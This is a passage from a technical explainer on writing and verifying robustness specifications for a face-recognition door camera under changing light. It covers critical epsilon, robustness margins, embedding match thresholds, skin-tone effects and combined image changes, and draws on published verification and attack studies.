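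But a pixel ball can be impossible to satisfy well before it contains another person. If the largest difference between Anna and Ben is 0.50, the picture halfway between them lies within 0.25 of both. With ε = 0.27, which covers one halving of the light, the balls around both photographs contain this picture, so a closed-list camera would have to identify it as both Anna and Ben. Dim light makes the problem worse because it shrinks the differences between people. At a quarter of the light, stored values fall to 53% of their original level, so a difference of 0.50 becomes 0.27. This may be why *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* found a smallest distance of only 0.07 for traffic signs, a dataset with many dark photographs. The company should therefore calculate the limit from its darkest photographs.

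*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) distinguishes separation from alignment. Classes are separated if there is a gap between any two, but they can still be misaligned, with some pictures closer to another class than to their own. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance without any misalignment is, in general, as hard as solving the recognition task itself. In practice, a lighting formula avoids most misalignment, because the exposure set around Anna's photograph contains only brighter and darker versions of that photograph. The set comes close to Ben's only where both pictures are nearly black or nearly white.

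### Measuring the largest safe epsilon

The company can measure how much each photograph can change before the network fails, instead of choosing one ε and counting how many photographs pass. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) calls this limit the critical epsilon, ε*. The network is provably right for every change up to ε*, and some larger change makes it fail. The paper objects to a fixed ε because an expert has to choose it in advance, possibly without the necessary knowledge. A fixed ε also hides differences between networks. If 90% of photographs pass at ε = 0.01 for two networks, those photographs may barely pass for one network but still pass at a much larger ε for the other.

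A proof for one ε also covers every smaller ε, so an engineer can find ε* by binary search, which needs at most eight queries for 200 candidate values. Some queries take much longer than others, so Bosman and colleagues run several at once with different values and cancel those no longer needed. For example, once a query proves ε = 0.02, the query for 0.01 can stop. When a query runs out of time, the result is a lower bound on ε*, which is safe but may be pessimistic.

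For 11 of 12 networks that read handwritten digits, the ε* values calculated across many images were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The values did not differ significantly between training images and new ones. For photographs of objects and traffic signs, the calculations took too much computation to give dependable distributions, and the values for most networks that had undergone adversarial training (training on deliberately altered images) did not follow the log-normal pattern.

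A whole distribution is awkward to put in a contract. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, reduce it to one number. The company first decides what share σ of photographs may fail, for example 5%, and the robustness margin is the ε that all but this share can tolerate:

P(ε* < ε_σ) = σ

They argue that engineers find it easier to choose a tolerable failure rate, σ, than an ε. To estimate the margin without assuming a distribution, they sort the critical epsilons. With 200 photographs and σ = 5%, the margin lies between the 5th and the 17th smallest value with about 95% confidence. If the company assumes a log-normal distribution, it needs only about 100 photographs, instead of at least 200, to tell reliably which of two networks is better. These figures come from three networks that recognise digits. The log-normal assumption is risky if the supplier trained the door camera's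 network for robustness, because Bosman and colleagues mostly found a different distribution for such networks.

The margin covers only photographs that the network recognises correctly in normal light. If the network fails on 10% of employees in normal light and σ is 5%, it fails on about 14.5% of all photographs at the margin. This is another reason to set a minimum accuracy.

This method also works for changes other than pixel balls, such as exposure. The engineer can search for the darkest k at which each photograph still passes and report, for example, that 95% of photographs tolerate a fall to 40% of normal light. A site manager can compare that figure directly with a light meter reading. Networks can rank differently on pixel balls and on haze, so the company needs a separate margin for each component.

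### Choosing epsilon after seeing the result

Suppose the supplier tries ε = 8/255, then 4/255, then 2/255, and reports that the camera is "formally verified" because the last attempt succeeded. The proof is valid, but the supplier chose the specification to fit the network. Any network that recognises Anna's photograph with some margin will pass if ε is small enough, so the company learns almost nothing from the word "verified" alone.

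If the supplier uses the same photographs to choose ε and to report the pass rate, the reported rate may be too favourable. This statistical part of the problem is easy to solve, because a classical inequality bounds the error for all values of ε at once. With 1,000 independent photographs, the measured pass rate is within 4.3 percentage points of the true one at every ε, with 95% confidence. The supplier can therefore choose ε after seeing the pass rate at every value, without misleading anyone about how often the network passes.

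Statistics cannot show that the chosen ε is large enough for the lighting at the entrance. Ma's advice to start with a simple specification and refine it is still sound, as long as the company fixes the target first. If the measurements at the entrance require k from 0.49 to 1.84, the engineer can begin with a narrower range to find mistakes early, and then widen it, split it or try another verifier, but the target remains the full range.

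If the proof only reaches k = 0.70, the report should give both that value and the 0.49 required for the door. The company can then ask for a better network or install a lamp that keeps the light above 70% of normal. The target may change if the lamp changes the operating domain or if someone finds an error in the measurements, but it should not change just because the verifier ran out of time.

### What the standards require

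ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a standard on formal methods for assessing neural networks, addresses this choice. It says that clearly defined attributes must describe the domain in which a network operates, and that these attributes "should be bounded in the robustness specification". In such standards, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" marks a requirement. The standard requires engineers to state a stability property if they want to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs. They may ask either whether the variation stays under a given threshold or how large the stable domain is. The second question permits a search for the critical epsilon, so engineers can legitimately report the largest provable value as long as they don't present it as the requirement.

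The clauses on the domain and on stability properties prescribe no ε, and the standard gives numbers only as examples. One example rotates a picture of a car by up to 5 degrees. Another describes a system that captures faces at least 40 × 40 pixels in size and more than 70% visible. Its performance degrades when the camera looks from more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below. The door-camera company needs limits for light, but the face example has none.

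The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. Applicants must define the operating domain, including the ranges of its parameters, and verify that the trained model is stable throughout it and robust in adverse conditions. They derive the ranges from the intended use, and EASA sets no general value for ε. This aviation guidance does not bind a company with a door camera, but the company could also define the ranges first and then do the proofs.

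## Which decisions must hold, and for which faces

A range such as k from 0.49 to 1.84 determines which pictures a component covers. The specification also needs a condition on the network's output for those pictures, and the company must decide whose photographs to check.

### Correct and unchanged decisions

Whether the specification requires correct decisions or only unchanged ones matters little for a network that identifies people well in normal light, but it matters a great deal for a bad network. Suppose a closed-list camera labels every picture "Anna". Its output never changes, so it satisfies the unchanged property for every photograph and every ε, even though the door opens for anyone. If the company has 200 employees with the same number of photographs each, this camera satisfies the correctness property on only 0.5% of the photographs.

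The unchanged property is still useful, because an engineer can check it on thousands of unlabelled pictures from the door and test accuracy in normal light separately. If the network is right on 99% of pictures in normal light, and a verifier proves that the decision is unchanged for 97% of pictures from the same source, then the network is right under all the covered lighting for at least 96%. The other 4% allows for the 1% that the network gets wrong in normal light and the 3% without a proof.

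### Separate properties for matches and refusals

An embedding network can be useless in two opposite ways. If it gives every picture the same embedding, all distances are 0 and everyone matches everyone. If it places every new picture far from every stored embedding, nobody matches and the door stays shut. Neither network ever changes a decision when the light changes. To rule out both, the company needs two properties for each photograph x of Anna:

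same person: for every x′ in S(x), ‖f(x′) − e_Anna‖ < τ

different person: for every x′ in S(x) and every other employee j, ‖f(x′) − e_j‖ ≥ τ

*FaceNet* (2015), which introduced one of the best-known face networks, separates the two kinds of error in the same way. It reports the share of same-person pairs that the network accepts and the share of different-person pairs that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold τ makes the same-person property easier to satisfy and the different-person property harder.

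The two properties can cover different ranges of light. A missed match leaves Anna waiting outside, while a false match lets in someone who shouldn't be there. An intruder can also choose when to come and bring a torch, so it makes sense to check the different-person property over a wider range than the site manager measured. As written, this property only compares employees with each other. The company can run the same check on photographs of people who don't work there, but nobody can list all strangers, so the result is an estimate from a sample.

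Both properties depend on τ, and suppliers may change it. *How Far is Too Far?* (2026) proposes a way to choose the threshold without the labelled data this usually requires. The method assumes that the distances form two humps, one for pairs of the same person and one for different people, and puts the threshold at the lowest point between them. This lets a supplier update τ at the door, with an average accuracy of 94%. But a proof of the same-person property at τ = 1.0 does not establish it at τ = 0.9, so the company would have to check again after such an update.

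### How far light may move an embedding

An engineer can avoid repeating the proofs by bounding how far the light moves an embedding, without reference to any particular threshold. Suppose a verifier has proved that no lighting in the set moves the embedding of either picture in a pair by more than δ:

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x′ in S(x)

Let d be the distance between the two embeddings in normal light and d′ the distance after the light has changed. Going directly from one changed embedding to the other can't be longer than the detour through the two original ones, so

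d′ ≤ δ + d + δ = d + 2δ

The same argument with the roles reversed gives d ≤ d′ + 2δ, so d′ is at least d − 2δ. A matching pair therefore still matches if d + 2δ < τ, and a non-matching pair is still refused if d − 2δ ≥ τ. At the door, the enrolled photograph is usually fixed and only the new picture varies. The distance then changes by at most δ, so the conditions become d + δ < τ and d − δ ≥ τ.

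Here is an invented example with τ = 1.0 and δ = 0.15:

| Pair | Distance in normal light | Both pictures vary | Only the door picture varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna and her enrolment photograph | 0.60 | At most 0.90, match | At most 0.75, match |
| Anna with new glasses and her enrolment photograph | 0.80 | At most 1.10, undecided | At most 0.95, match |
| Anna and Ben | 1.20 | At least 0.90, undecided | At least 1.05, refusal |
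| Anna and Chloe | 1.40 | At least 1.10, refusal | At least 1.25, refusal |

An "undecided" decision may still hold, because the conditions assume that the embedding moves straight towards or away from the other one. If light moves Anna's embedding by 0.15 at a right angle to that line, a distance of 0.80 only grows to about 0.81. A query about the distance itself can therefore succeed where the δ condition fails. But δ can be reused. When the company hires someone, the software computes one new embedding and compares distances. The proofs about everyone else's photographs remain valid, as they do when the supplier changes τ.

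The calculation works only with ordinary distances. *FaceNet* compares squared distances, so an engineer must first take the square root of its threshold. Other systems use cosine similarity, a score c that is 1 for identical directions. For embeddings of length 1, the distance d satisfies d² = 2 − 2c, so a required similarity of 0.5 corresponds to τ = 1.0.

Some systems have no threshold and pick the employee with the nearest stored embedding. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) proves the corresponding condition for image search. The margin is the distance to the nearest wrong embedding minus the distance to the nearest right one, and the answer stays right if the new picture's embedding moves by less than half the margin. With Anna at 0.60 and Ben at 1.20, the margin is 0.60, so δ may be anything below 0.30. With a threshold of 1.0, δ may only be up to 0.20, or Ben's record could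 also match. The nearest-embedding rule tolerates a larger change in light in this case, but it identifies every stranger as an employee.

### Proofs about face networks

Researchers have published very little on verifying face networks, and the closest work concerns changes other than light. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) studied ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet on computer-generated faces. They varied pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses within limits they judged would leave the identity intact. Under a PGD attack on 5,000 faces, ArcFace still recognised 84.9% and the other two networks 76.9% and 71.0%. Changes to eyeglasses contributed most to the errors. Accuracy under attack fell from around 85% with 5,000 identities to around 70% with a million, so recognising 200 employees at a door is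 an easier task.

The team then tried to certify 500 faces by randomized smoothing, which adds random changes to the input many times and averages the answers. They call the certified accuracy "remarkably low", but this doesn't support their conclusion that stronger attacks can fool the networks. A failed certificate only means that the method found no proof, and a different attack had found only between 3 and 13 failures among 5,000 faces within the same limits. The certificates also apply to the averaged network, not the original.

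Smoothing can also produce a δ for embeddings. RetrievalGuard averages the embeddings of many noisy copies of a picture, and the averaged embedding can't move faster than a known rate, whatever the original network does. If the embeddings have length at most F, the noise has standard deviation σ and the margin is d, the nearest match stays right for every change of total size up to

r = 2σ · Φ⁻¹(1/2 + d/(8F))

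where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. "Total size" is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes (the L2 norm), which makes the guarantee very weak for light, since light changes all 37,632 values at once. The margin can't exceed 2F, so r is at most 1.35σ. Even with σ = 1, noise as large as the whole range from black to white, this allows a uniform shift of 1.35/√37,632 = 0.007, or less than two of 255 levels.

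These guarantees hold only with high probability. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing methods typically keep the rate of wrong certificates below 0.1% but need thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per image. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) derives similar guarantees for classifiers that compare embeddings. Neither that paper nor *RetrievalGuard* models a change in light. A company that wants a δ for exposure would have to combine the added input layer with a verifier itself. There are no published results on face networks from which it could estimate how tight the bound would be.

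### One photograph at a time

Even if the engineer obtains local proofs for a thousand photographs, a new picture of Anna may fall outside every set they cover. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured this problem for handwritten digits. They compared all pairs of images of the same digit and found that even the closest pair differed in some pixel by clearly more than 0.05, the largest ε in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs around the training images covered none of the test images. Faces probably have the same problem because people move their heads, and an exposure set does not cover changes of pose.

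Geng and colleagues propose describing a class by its pattern of neuron activations. For the digit 1, they listed the ReLU neurons that were active for at least 99% of the training images and those inactive for at least 99%. A verifier then proved that the network classifies every image that follows this pattern as a 1, however far the image is from the training images. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%, and no test images of other digits.

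At the door, the software could check whether Anna's picture at dusk follows her pattern, and if so, the proof would guarantee that the network outputs "Anna". But it wouldn't guarantee that the person is Anna, because an impostor whose picture follows the pattern would get the same output. The method also needs many photographs of each person. It worked less well on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where Geng and colleagues had to combine patterns with pixel balls and could prove only three of seven cases at ε = 0.12.

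### Specifications for every input

Another response is to write a global specification, which covers every input rather than only those near known ones. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, explain why such a specification can't simply require the same answer for any two pictures that differ by at most ε. If no pixel differs by more than 0.50 between Anna's picture and Ben's, an engineer can turn one into the other in 50 steps with ε = 0.01. Each step must preserve the answer, so Anna and Ben must get the same one, and so must everyone else.

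Boetius and Leue describe two workable alternatives. The network can have an extra output that means "not robust here", which the door software could treat as a reason to switch on a lamp and try again. Or the specification can limit how much the output changes in each step. For an embedding network, that is the δ condition extended to all pictures in the input domain X:

for all x and x′ in X: if no pixel differs by more than ε, then ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

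Lipschitz continuity, a closely related property, limits the change in the output to at most a fixed multiple K of the change in the input. Checking any of these properties means comparing two runs of the same network. Boetius and Leue do this with existing verifiers by building one large network. In it, a small network generates pairs of inputs, two copies of the original network process them, and another network checks the outputs.

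Verifying this property takes a lot of computation because both pictures can vary over the whole domain. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best earlier method for its version of the property had scaled to 15 ReLU neurons. The paper's tool, TwoSafe, tracks the difference between the two runs directly and handled a network with 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs. With ε = 0.001 this took seconds, but an aircraft controller with 300 ReLUs took almost two hours at one setting. At ε = 0.01, several verification attempts on the 561-input network ran out of time or memory.

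Verification tools for image networks have been applied to small domains. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) verified networks with up to about 9,500 neurons. For digits and CIFAR-10, however, the domain X was a box around a seed image in which each pixel could change by at most 12/256, so their "global" properties covered only images close to the seed. Their method solved 50 of 156 problems on a convolutional digit network and 33 of 158 on CIFAR-10, including those a simpler tool had already solved. A face network has far more neurons than any of these networks.

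Athavale and colleagues also relax the requirement in a way that suits a door. Their symmetric property requires two similar inputs to get the same answer only if the network is confident about both. The counterpart for matching is a range of distances in which the system takes another picture. Suppose it opens the door below a distance of 0.9, refuses at 1.1 or more, and retries in between. If light moves an embedding by at most 0.15 and the enrolment photograph is fixed, a change from normal light can't turn a match into a refusal or a refusal into a match. But Anna may have to try several times, and she may never get in if the light doesn't improve.

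A global specification in terms of pixel differences has a more basic problem with light, which faster tools won't solve. With ε = 0.27, which covers one halving of the light, the picture halfway between Anna's and Ben's can again lie in the pixel balls around both. If no change of this size moves an embedding by more than 0.15, their embeddings are then at most 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 apart. With a match threshold of 1.0, the door would open for Ben as Anna, so no network can satisfy this specification and still tell the two apart.

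The same argument limits the usefulness of networks whose architecture guarantees a Lipschitz constant. *LipNeXt* extends this approach to billion-parameter models. The approach has the advantage of giving a bound for every picture, including ones not yet taken. But the bound treats a change of light and a change of person alike if they alter the pixels by the same amount, so such a network is better suited to sensor noise than to changing light. The company should also check the program that issues the certificates, since Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an attacker could exploit errors in earlier certifiers.

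A global specification for light would have to link x and x′ by the exposure formula instead of by pixel differences. This introduces a product of two variables, the same obstacle that arises for contrast when the pixels vary. For now, local proofs on a random sample of photographs are more practical.

### From a sample to a failure rate

The calculation for accuracy in normal light also works for proofs, except that a "success" now means that the decision is right for every covered lighting of the photograph. If a verifier proves the property for all of n randomly chosen photographs, the company can be 95% confident that the true share without a proof is below about 3/n. Failures in the sample raise the bound:

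| Photographs checked | No failures | One failure | Five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 20% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 1.0% |

Unanswered queries have to count as failures. Suppose the verifier proves 960 of 1,000 photographs and runs out of time on the other 40. A supplier who drops those 40 could report no failures among 960 and claim a bound of 0.3%, but the correct bound on the share without a proof is about 5.2%. Dropping them is misleading because verifiers tend to run out of time where the margin is small, which is also where real errors are most likely. The report should give separate counts of proved, refuted and undecided photographs, so that the company can see how much of the shortfall comes from the verifier.

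The photographs also have to be independent. From a thousand photographs of 50 employees, 20 of each, the company may learn a lot about those 50 people but much less about the next person it hires. For a claim about new employees, n is closer to 50 than to 1,000.

Pooling the results can hide a complete failure in one group. If 50 of the 1,000 photographs show the employees with the darkest skin, and the network fails on all 50 but passes on the rest, the overall pass rate is still 95%. The company needs a separate result for each group, but these results are less precise. Even with no failures, 50 photographs only show that the failure rate in that group is below about 6%, twenty times the bound for the whole sample. If the company checks six groups, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the six bounds is wrong can be as high as 26%. Keeping that chance at 5% raises the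 bound for a group of 50 to about 9%.

### Light and skin

Differences between groups are likely, because how well a camera captures a face depends on both the light and the skin. The best evidence comes from the Maryland Test Facility, which tests commercial face recognition systems for the US Department of Homeland Security. Vemury and Sirotin (2022), in *Assessing variation in human skin tone to inform face recognition system design*, measured the facial skin of more than 1,000 volunteers with a colorimeter. Lightness ranged from 23 to 66 on a scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). By the standard conversion, the darkest skin reflected about 4% of the light and the lightest about 35%, or about nine times as much.

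Skin tone affected results in 85 of the 158 combinations of camera and matching software the facility tested. Volunteers with lighter skin had higher scores when the system compared them with their own photographs, and cameras more often failed to capture people with darker skin. The scores were more closely related to measured skin tone than to race. But the effect varied between cameras, and the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group. Vemury and Sirotin suspect that poor images explain some of the differences, and report both under- and overexposure. In an earlier presentation, Sirotin (2021) lists adjusting the lighting among possible remedies.

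Darker skin is not always a disadvantage, so the company can't assume in advance which group will do worse. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) used police photographs of women and a matcher based on ArcFace that takes 112 × 112 images, like the door camera. White women had lower same-person scores than African American women, and many of their pictures were overexposed, with large areas of skin close to pure white. When the team selected pairs of photographs with almost the same overall brightness, the gap between the groups shrank by up to 46.8%. Selecting pairs by how the brightness values were distributed over the face reduced it by up to 57.6%. The selected pairs may also have been more alike in other ways, so brightness may not account for the whole reduction.

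Pangelinan and colleagues also summarise their earlier finding that the software more often failed to match two pictures of the same person if their exposure differed greatly, and more often confused different people if both pictures were too dark or both too bright. Treating the enrolment photograph as fixed in good light is therefore risky for the different-person property. If some employees enrolled in a dim office, the company should check those photographs as they are, or let both pictures vary and use the condition with 2δ.

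A simple calculation shows how the same change in light can affect two faces differently. Assume that the camera stores a white sheet of paper as 1 and uses a gamma of 2.2. The darkest skin in the Maryland sample then has a stored value of about 0.23 and the lightest about 0.62. Consider a facial feature that reflects a fifth less light than the skin around it:

| | Darkest skin | Lightest skin |
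|---|---|---|
| Stored value in normal light | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Difference between feature and skin in normal light | 0.022 | 0.060 |
| The same difference on the darkest evening (k = 0.49) | 0.016 | 0.043 |
| Increase in light before the skin is pure white | 26-fold | 2.8-fold |

Dim light is the greater risk for the darkest skin and glare for the lightest. The noise ball with ε = 0.026 from the camera example is larger than the feature on the darkest skin but less than half as large as the feature on the lightest. A specification with the same ε is therefore much harder for the network to meet for dark-skinned employees. Part of this difference is real, because noise does obscure faint features, but part arises because the ball allows all the pixels of a feature to change in the same direction at once, which random noise almost never does.

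The required range of light should be the same for everyone, even if the proofs fail for one group, because the lamp and the sun don't depend on who is at the door. A camera that sets its exposure from the face is an exception, because the range of stored values then depends on the skin. In that case, the engineer should repeat the measurements at the door with mannequins of several skin tones, ideally spanning lightness values from 23 to 66.

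The company needs results for both properties for each group. It should check the different-person property on pairs within the same group as well as across groups, because the network may confuse people in the same group more easily, and pooling the results with many easy pairs can hide this. Colorimeter readings are a better basis for forming the groups than the door pictures, because Vemury and Sirotin found that commercial systems do not reproduce skin tone reliably.

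The software that finds and crops the face also needs a check for each group, although these properties do not cover it. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* reports that, in one study, older face detectors in open-source packages missed 0.28% of faces with the lightest skin and 24.34% of those with the darkest. If the door camera used such a detector, the matching network would never receive images of many employees with the darkest skin, and a proof about its embeddings would not help them get in.

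## Checking components separately and together

On a damp evening, the door camera's picture may be both darker and flatter than normal, because the light has faded and the lens has misted over. Suppose a verifier has proved one component for darkening and another for loss of contrast. If S_1(x) contains the darkened versions of Anna's photograph and S_2(x) the low-contrast versions, the proofs cover every picture that is in S_1(x) or in S_2(x). The evening picture is usually in neither, because it results from applying one change to the output of the other:

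x′ = g_2(g_1(x, p_1), p_2)

A joint property is a specification for all such pictures. Both parameters vary at once, each within its own range. If each range includes "no change", the joint set contains S_1(x), S_2(x) and all their combinations.

### Two safe changes that fail together

Proving that a network is robust to each component separately doesn't prove that it is robust to both together, as a made-up network with two inputs shows. The original picture has the pixel values (0.9, 0.7), and the network accepts the face if the first value exceeds the second by more than 0.08. One component shifts both values by the same amount, up to 0.15 in either direction, and clips them at 1. The other multiplies each value's distance from 0.5 by a contrast factor between 0.5 and 1.

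| Change | Pixel values in a worst case | Smallest gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.90, 0.70) | 0.20 | Accepted |
| Shift | (1.00, 0.85) | 0.15 | Accepted |
| Contrast loss | (0.70, 0.60) | 0.10 | Accepted |
| Shift, then contrast loss | (0.75, 0.675) | 0.075 | Rejected |
| Contrast loss, then shift | (0.85, 0.75) | 0.10 | Accepted |

The shift reduces the gap by a quarter, from 0.2 to 0.15, because the first value stops at 1 while the second keeps rising. The contrast loss then halves the gap to 0.075, which is too small.

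Random testing could easily miss this failure. It occurs only when the shift is at least 0.14 and the contrast factor is at most 0.53, which is true of only about 0.1% of all combinations. Testing a hundred random combinations would have about a 10% chance of revealing it. An engineer could find this failure by trying the extreme values of both parameters, but a real network may also fail in the middle of the ranges.

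### The order of the changes

When the contrast loss is applied first, the network accepts every picture, because the loss pulls the bright value away from 1 and clipping does less damage. A joint property therefore has to state the order of the changes, or the company needs a separate property for each order. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* that N changes have N! possible orders, which is 120 for five changes.

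Most of these orders make no physical sense. *CoRE-UIR* (2026), a paper on restoring aerial and satellite images, simulates combined damage one stage at a time, for example fog and then low light, so that each stage keeps its physical meaning. At the door, the natural order follows the path of the light. Lamps and sun illuminate the face, the lens may add haze, the sensor adds noise and clips, and software processes the result. Mist on the lens reduces contrast before the sensor clips, and the two-pixel network accepts all such pictures. It rejects some pictures if the camera's software reduces contrast after clipping, so the company should ask the supplier what the software does.

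Adding the separate effects does not give the correct image either. In the example, the largest shift changes the pixels by (+0.10, +0.15) and the strongest contrast loss changes them by (−0.20, −0.10). Adding both to the original gives (0.80, 0.75), with a gap of 0.05, which is wrong whichever change is applied first. *Beyond Additive Composition* (2026) measured the same problem with darkening and snow in synthetic images. The effect on the image of increasing the darkening from 0.3 to 0.5 depended on how much snow was already there, and the effect of more snow depended on the darkening.

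### The Airbus runway classifier

The runway study by Elboher and colleagues compares separate and joint proofs on a network for an industrial task. In 2020, Airbus finished ATTOL, a project to develop an aircraft that could taxi, take off, approach and land by itself. Airbus recorded video on 400 flights over two years for the project. While taxiing, pilots have to manage the flight plan and the aircraft and watch for objects on the tarmac. A network that identifies these objects could make their work easier.

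The researchers verified a prototype that Airbus did not intend for real flights. The prototype takes a 32 × 32-pixel greyscale picture, reduced from a 224 × 224 crop around one object, and classifies it as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or a picture without an object. The network has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test pictures correctly (85.3%). The researchers then used the verifier Marabou to check its robustness on those 1,145 pictures to noise (a pixel ball), brightness changes (a uniform shift) and contrast changes.

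For noise and brightness, the researchers used a grid of five noise levels from 0 to 0.2 and six brightness levels from 0 to 0.5, which gives 30 combinations per picture. A single query could run for more than six hours, so they reduced the number of queries by relying on monotonicity, meaning that widening a range can never remove a counterexample. Monotonicity also makes the binary search for a critical epsilon possible.

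Their algorithm starts at the highest noise level and the smallest brightness range. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger brightness range at that noise level also fails, so the algorithm moves to the next lower noise level. If the verifier finds a proof, every lower noise level for that brightness range is also safe, so the algorithm moves to the next larger range. It follows the border between proofs and counterexamples across the grid, so the number of queries grows with the length of the grid's sides instead of its area. It made 13,231 queries and deduced the other 59% of the results. For contrast changes, which have only one parameter, a binary search avoided 62% of the queries.

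The analysis ran out of time on 48 pictures. For the remaining 1,097, the number with a proof was:

| Noise | Brightness 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,097 | 1,073 | 1,044 | 1,013 | 988 | 958 |
| 0.05 | 235 | 194 | 146 | 100 | 69 | 52 |
| 0.1 | 14 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Marabou proved 958 pictures (87%) safe under brightness changes of up to 0.5, and 235 (21%) safe under noise of up to 0.05. With both changes allowed, it proved only 52 (5%) safe.

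Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a picture that fails under noise alone also fails under the combination. But of the 1,097 pictures, at least 958 + 235 − 1,097 = 96 passed both separate checks, and only 52 passed the joint check. At least 44 pictures therefore had a proof for each component but not for the combination, and a company that relied on the separate proofs would have counted them as safe.

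A missing proof does not mean that the network fails, and Marabou left many queries undecided. For noise of 0.05 alone, it found counterexamples for 325 pictures and gave no answer for 537. But the counterexamples also suggest that the changes interact. With noise of 0.05 and brightness of 0.4 together, Marabou found counterexamples for 533 pictures, compared with 325 for that noise alone and 109 for that brightness alone. So for at least 533 − 325 − 109 = 99 pictures, it found a counterexample only when both changes were allowed. Some of these pictures may also have counterexamples with noise alone that Marabou did not find in time.

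The study's appendix wrongly lists 1,093 counterexamples for noise of 0.05 with brightness of 0.5. Together with the 52 proofs this makes 1,145, more than the 1,097 pictures in the table. It also exceeds the 936 counterexamples at twice the noise, which is impossible because increasing the noise cannot remove counterexamples. Since the network classified 1,145 pictures correctly at the start, the researchers probably counted every picture without a proof as a counterexample. The true number should lie between 533 and 936. The 52 proofs fit the neighbouring values, so the comparison of 958, 235 and 52 still holds.

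### Combining contrast with noise

Elboher and colleagues did not combine contrast with noise, because the contrast factor c would then multiply pixel values that also vary.

There is a way around this for a single photograph. If μ is the fixed mean pixel value and the noise p_i comes after the contrast change, the new value is

x′_i = μ + c(x_i − μ) + p_i

Here x_i is a fixed number from the photograph, so c and p_i are both multiplied only by constants. If the noise comes first, the contrast change scales it by c. With c at most 1.5, noise of up to 0.02 becomes noise of up to 0.03, and the engineer can use the same formula with p_i between −0.03 and 0.03. This set is somewhat larger than necessary, so the engineer has to check whether a counterexample could occur in practice.

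Brightness and contrast can share a query in the same way, with b in place of p_i. The order that failed in the two-pixel example is harder because clipping comes between the two changes, so c multiplies a clipped value. Setting d = c · b removes the product, since for positive c

c · min(1, x_i + b) = min(c, c · x_i + d)

A ReLU can compute the minimum, because min(c, w) = c − ReLU(c − w). The query must also require d to lie between −0.15c and 0.15c, so the verifier has to accept a condition that links two inputs, not just a separate interval for each.

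### Attacks with several changes at once

Experiments with attacks show a similar drop on larger networks. Hsiung and colleagues combined up to six changes: hue, saturation, rotation, brightness, contrast and perturbations within a pixel ball. Their attack adjusts each change in turn by projected gradient descent and searches for the most damaging order in which to apply them. For CIFAR-10, brightness could shift by up to 0.2 in either direction, the contrast factor ranged from 0.7 to 1.3, and the pixel ball had ε = 8/255. The table gives the percentage of pictures that three versions of ResNet50 classified correctly under attack.

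| Training | No change | Brightness | Contrast | Pixel ball | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 92.1 | 93.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against pixel balls | 87.0 | 77.0 | 79.9 | 53.5 | 19.1 |
| Against combined changes | 82.1 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 46.6 | 32.5 |

The network trained against pixel balls had an accuracy of 87.0% without any attack. The brightness attack reduced this by 10.0 percentage points, the contrast attack by 7.1 and the pixel-ball attack by 33.5, which adds up to 50.6. Even if no two attacks had defeated the same picture, 87.0 − 50.6 = 36.4% of pictures would have withstood all three separately. Only 19.1% withstood the combination. So at least 17% of the pictures withstood each attack alone but not all three together.

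Combining changes also lowers accuracy further when none of them involves a pixel ball. On ImageNet, an ordinary network classified 50.9% of pictures correctly when the attack could alter only the hue, and 21.1% when it could also alter saturation, rotation, brightness and contrast. A door camera would rarely capture such pictures, because the attacks search for the worst values and could move the hue anywhere on the colour wheel. But the door camera's specification also covers the worst case within its ranges.

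Hsiung and colleagues also tested how much the order of the changes matters. On an ImageNet network trained against pixel balls, changing the contrast first and then the individual pixels made the network misclassify 58.2% of the pictures it had originally classified correctly. The opposite order made it misclassify 48.8%. With brightness instead of contrast, the figures were 56.5% and 50.9%. At the door, light changes before the sensor adds noise, so the more damaging order is also the realistic one.

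In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) looked for combinations of image changes that greatly reduce accuracy while leaving the picture recognisable. They applied speckle noise, glass blur, brightness changes and coarser pixels to 10,000 small photographs. Each change had six levels, including "none", which gives 6^4 = 1,296 combinations. They tested all of them and kept those for which no other combination caused a larger loss of accuracy without altering the pictures more. Of the 27 combinations kept, 18 involved at least two changes when similarity was measured one way, and 23 when it was measured another way, so testing one change at a time would have missed most of them.

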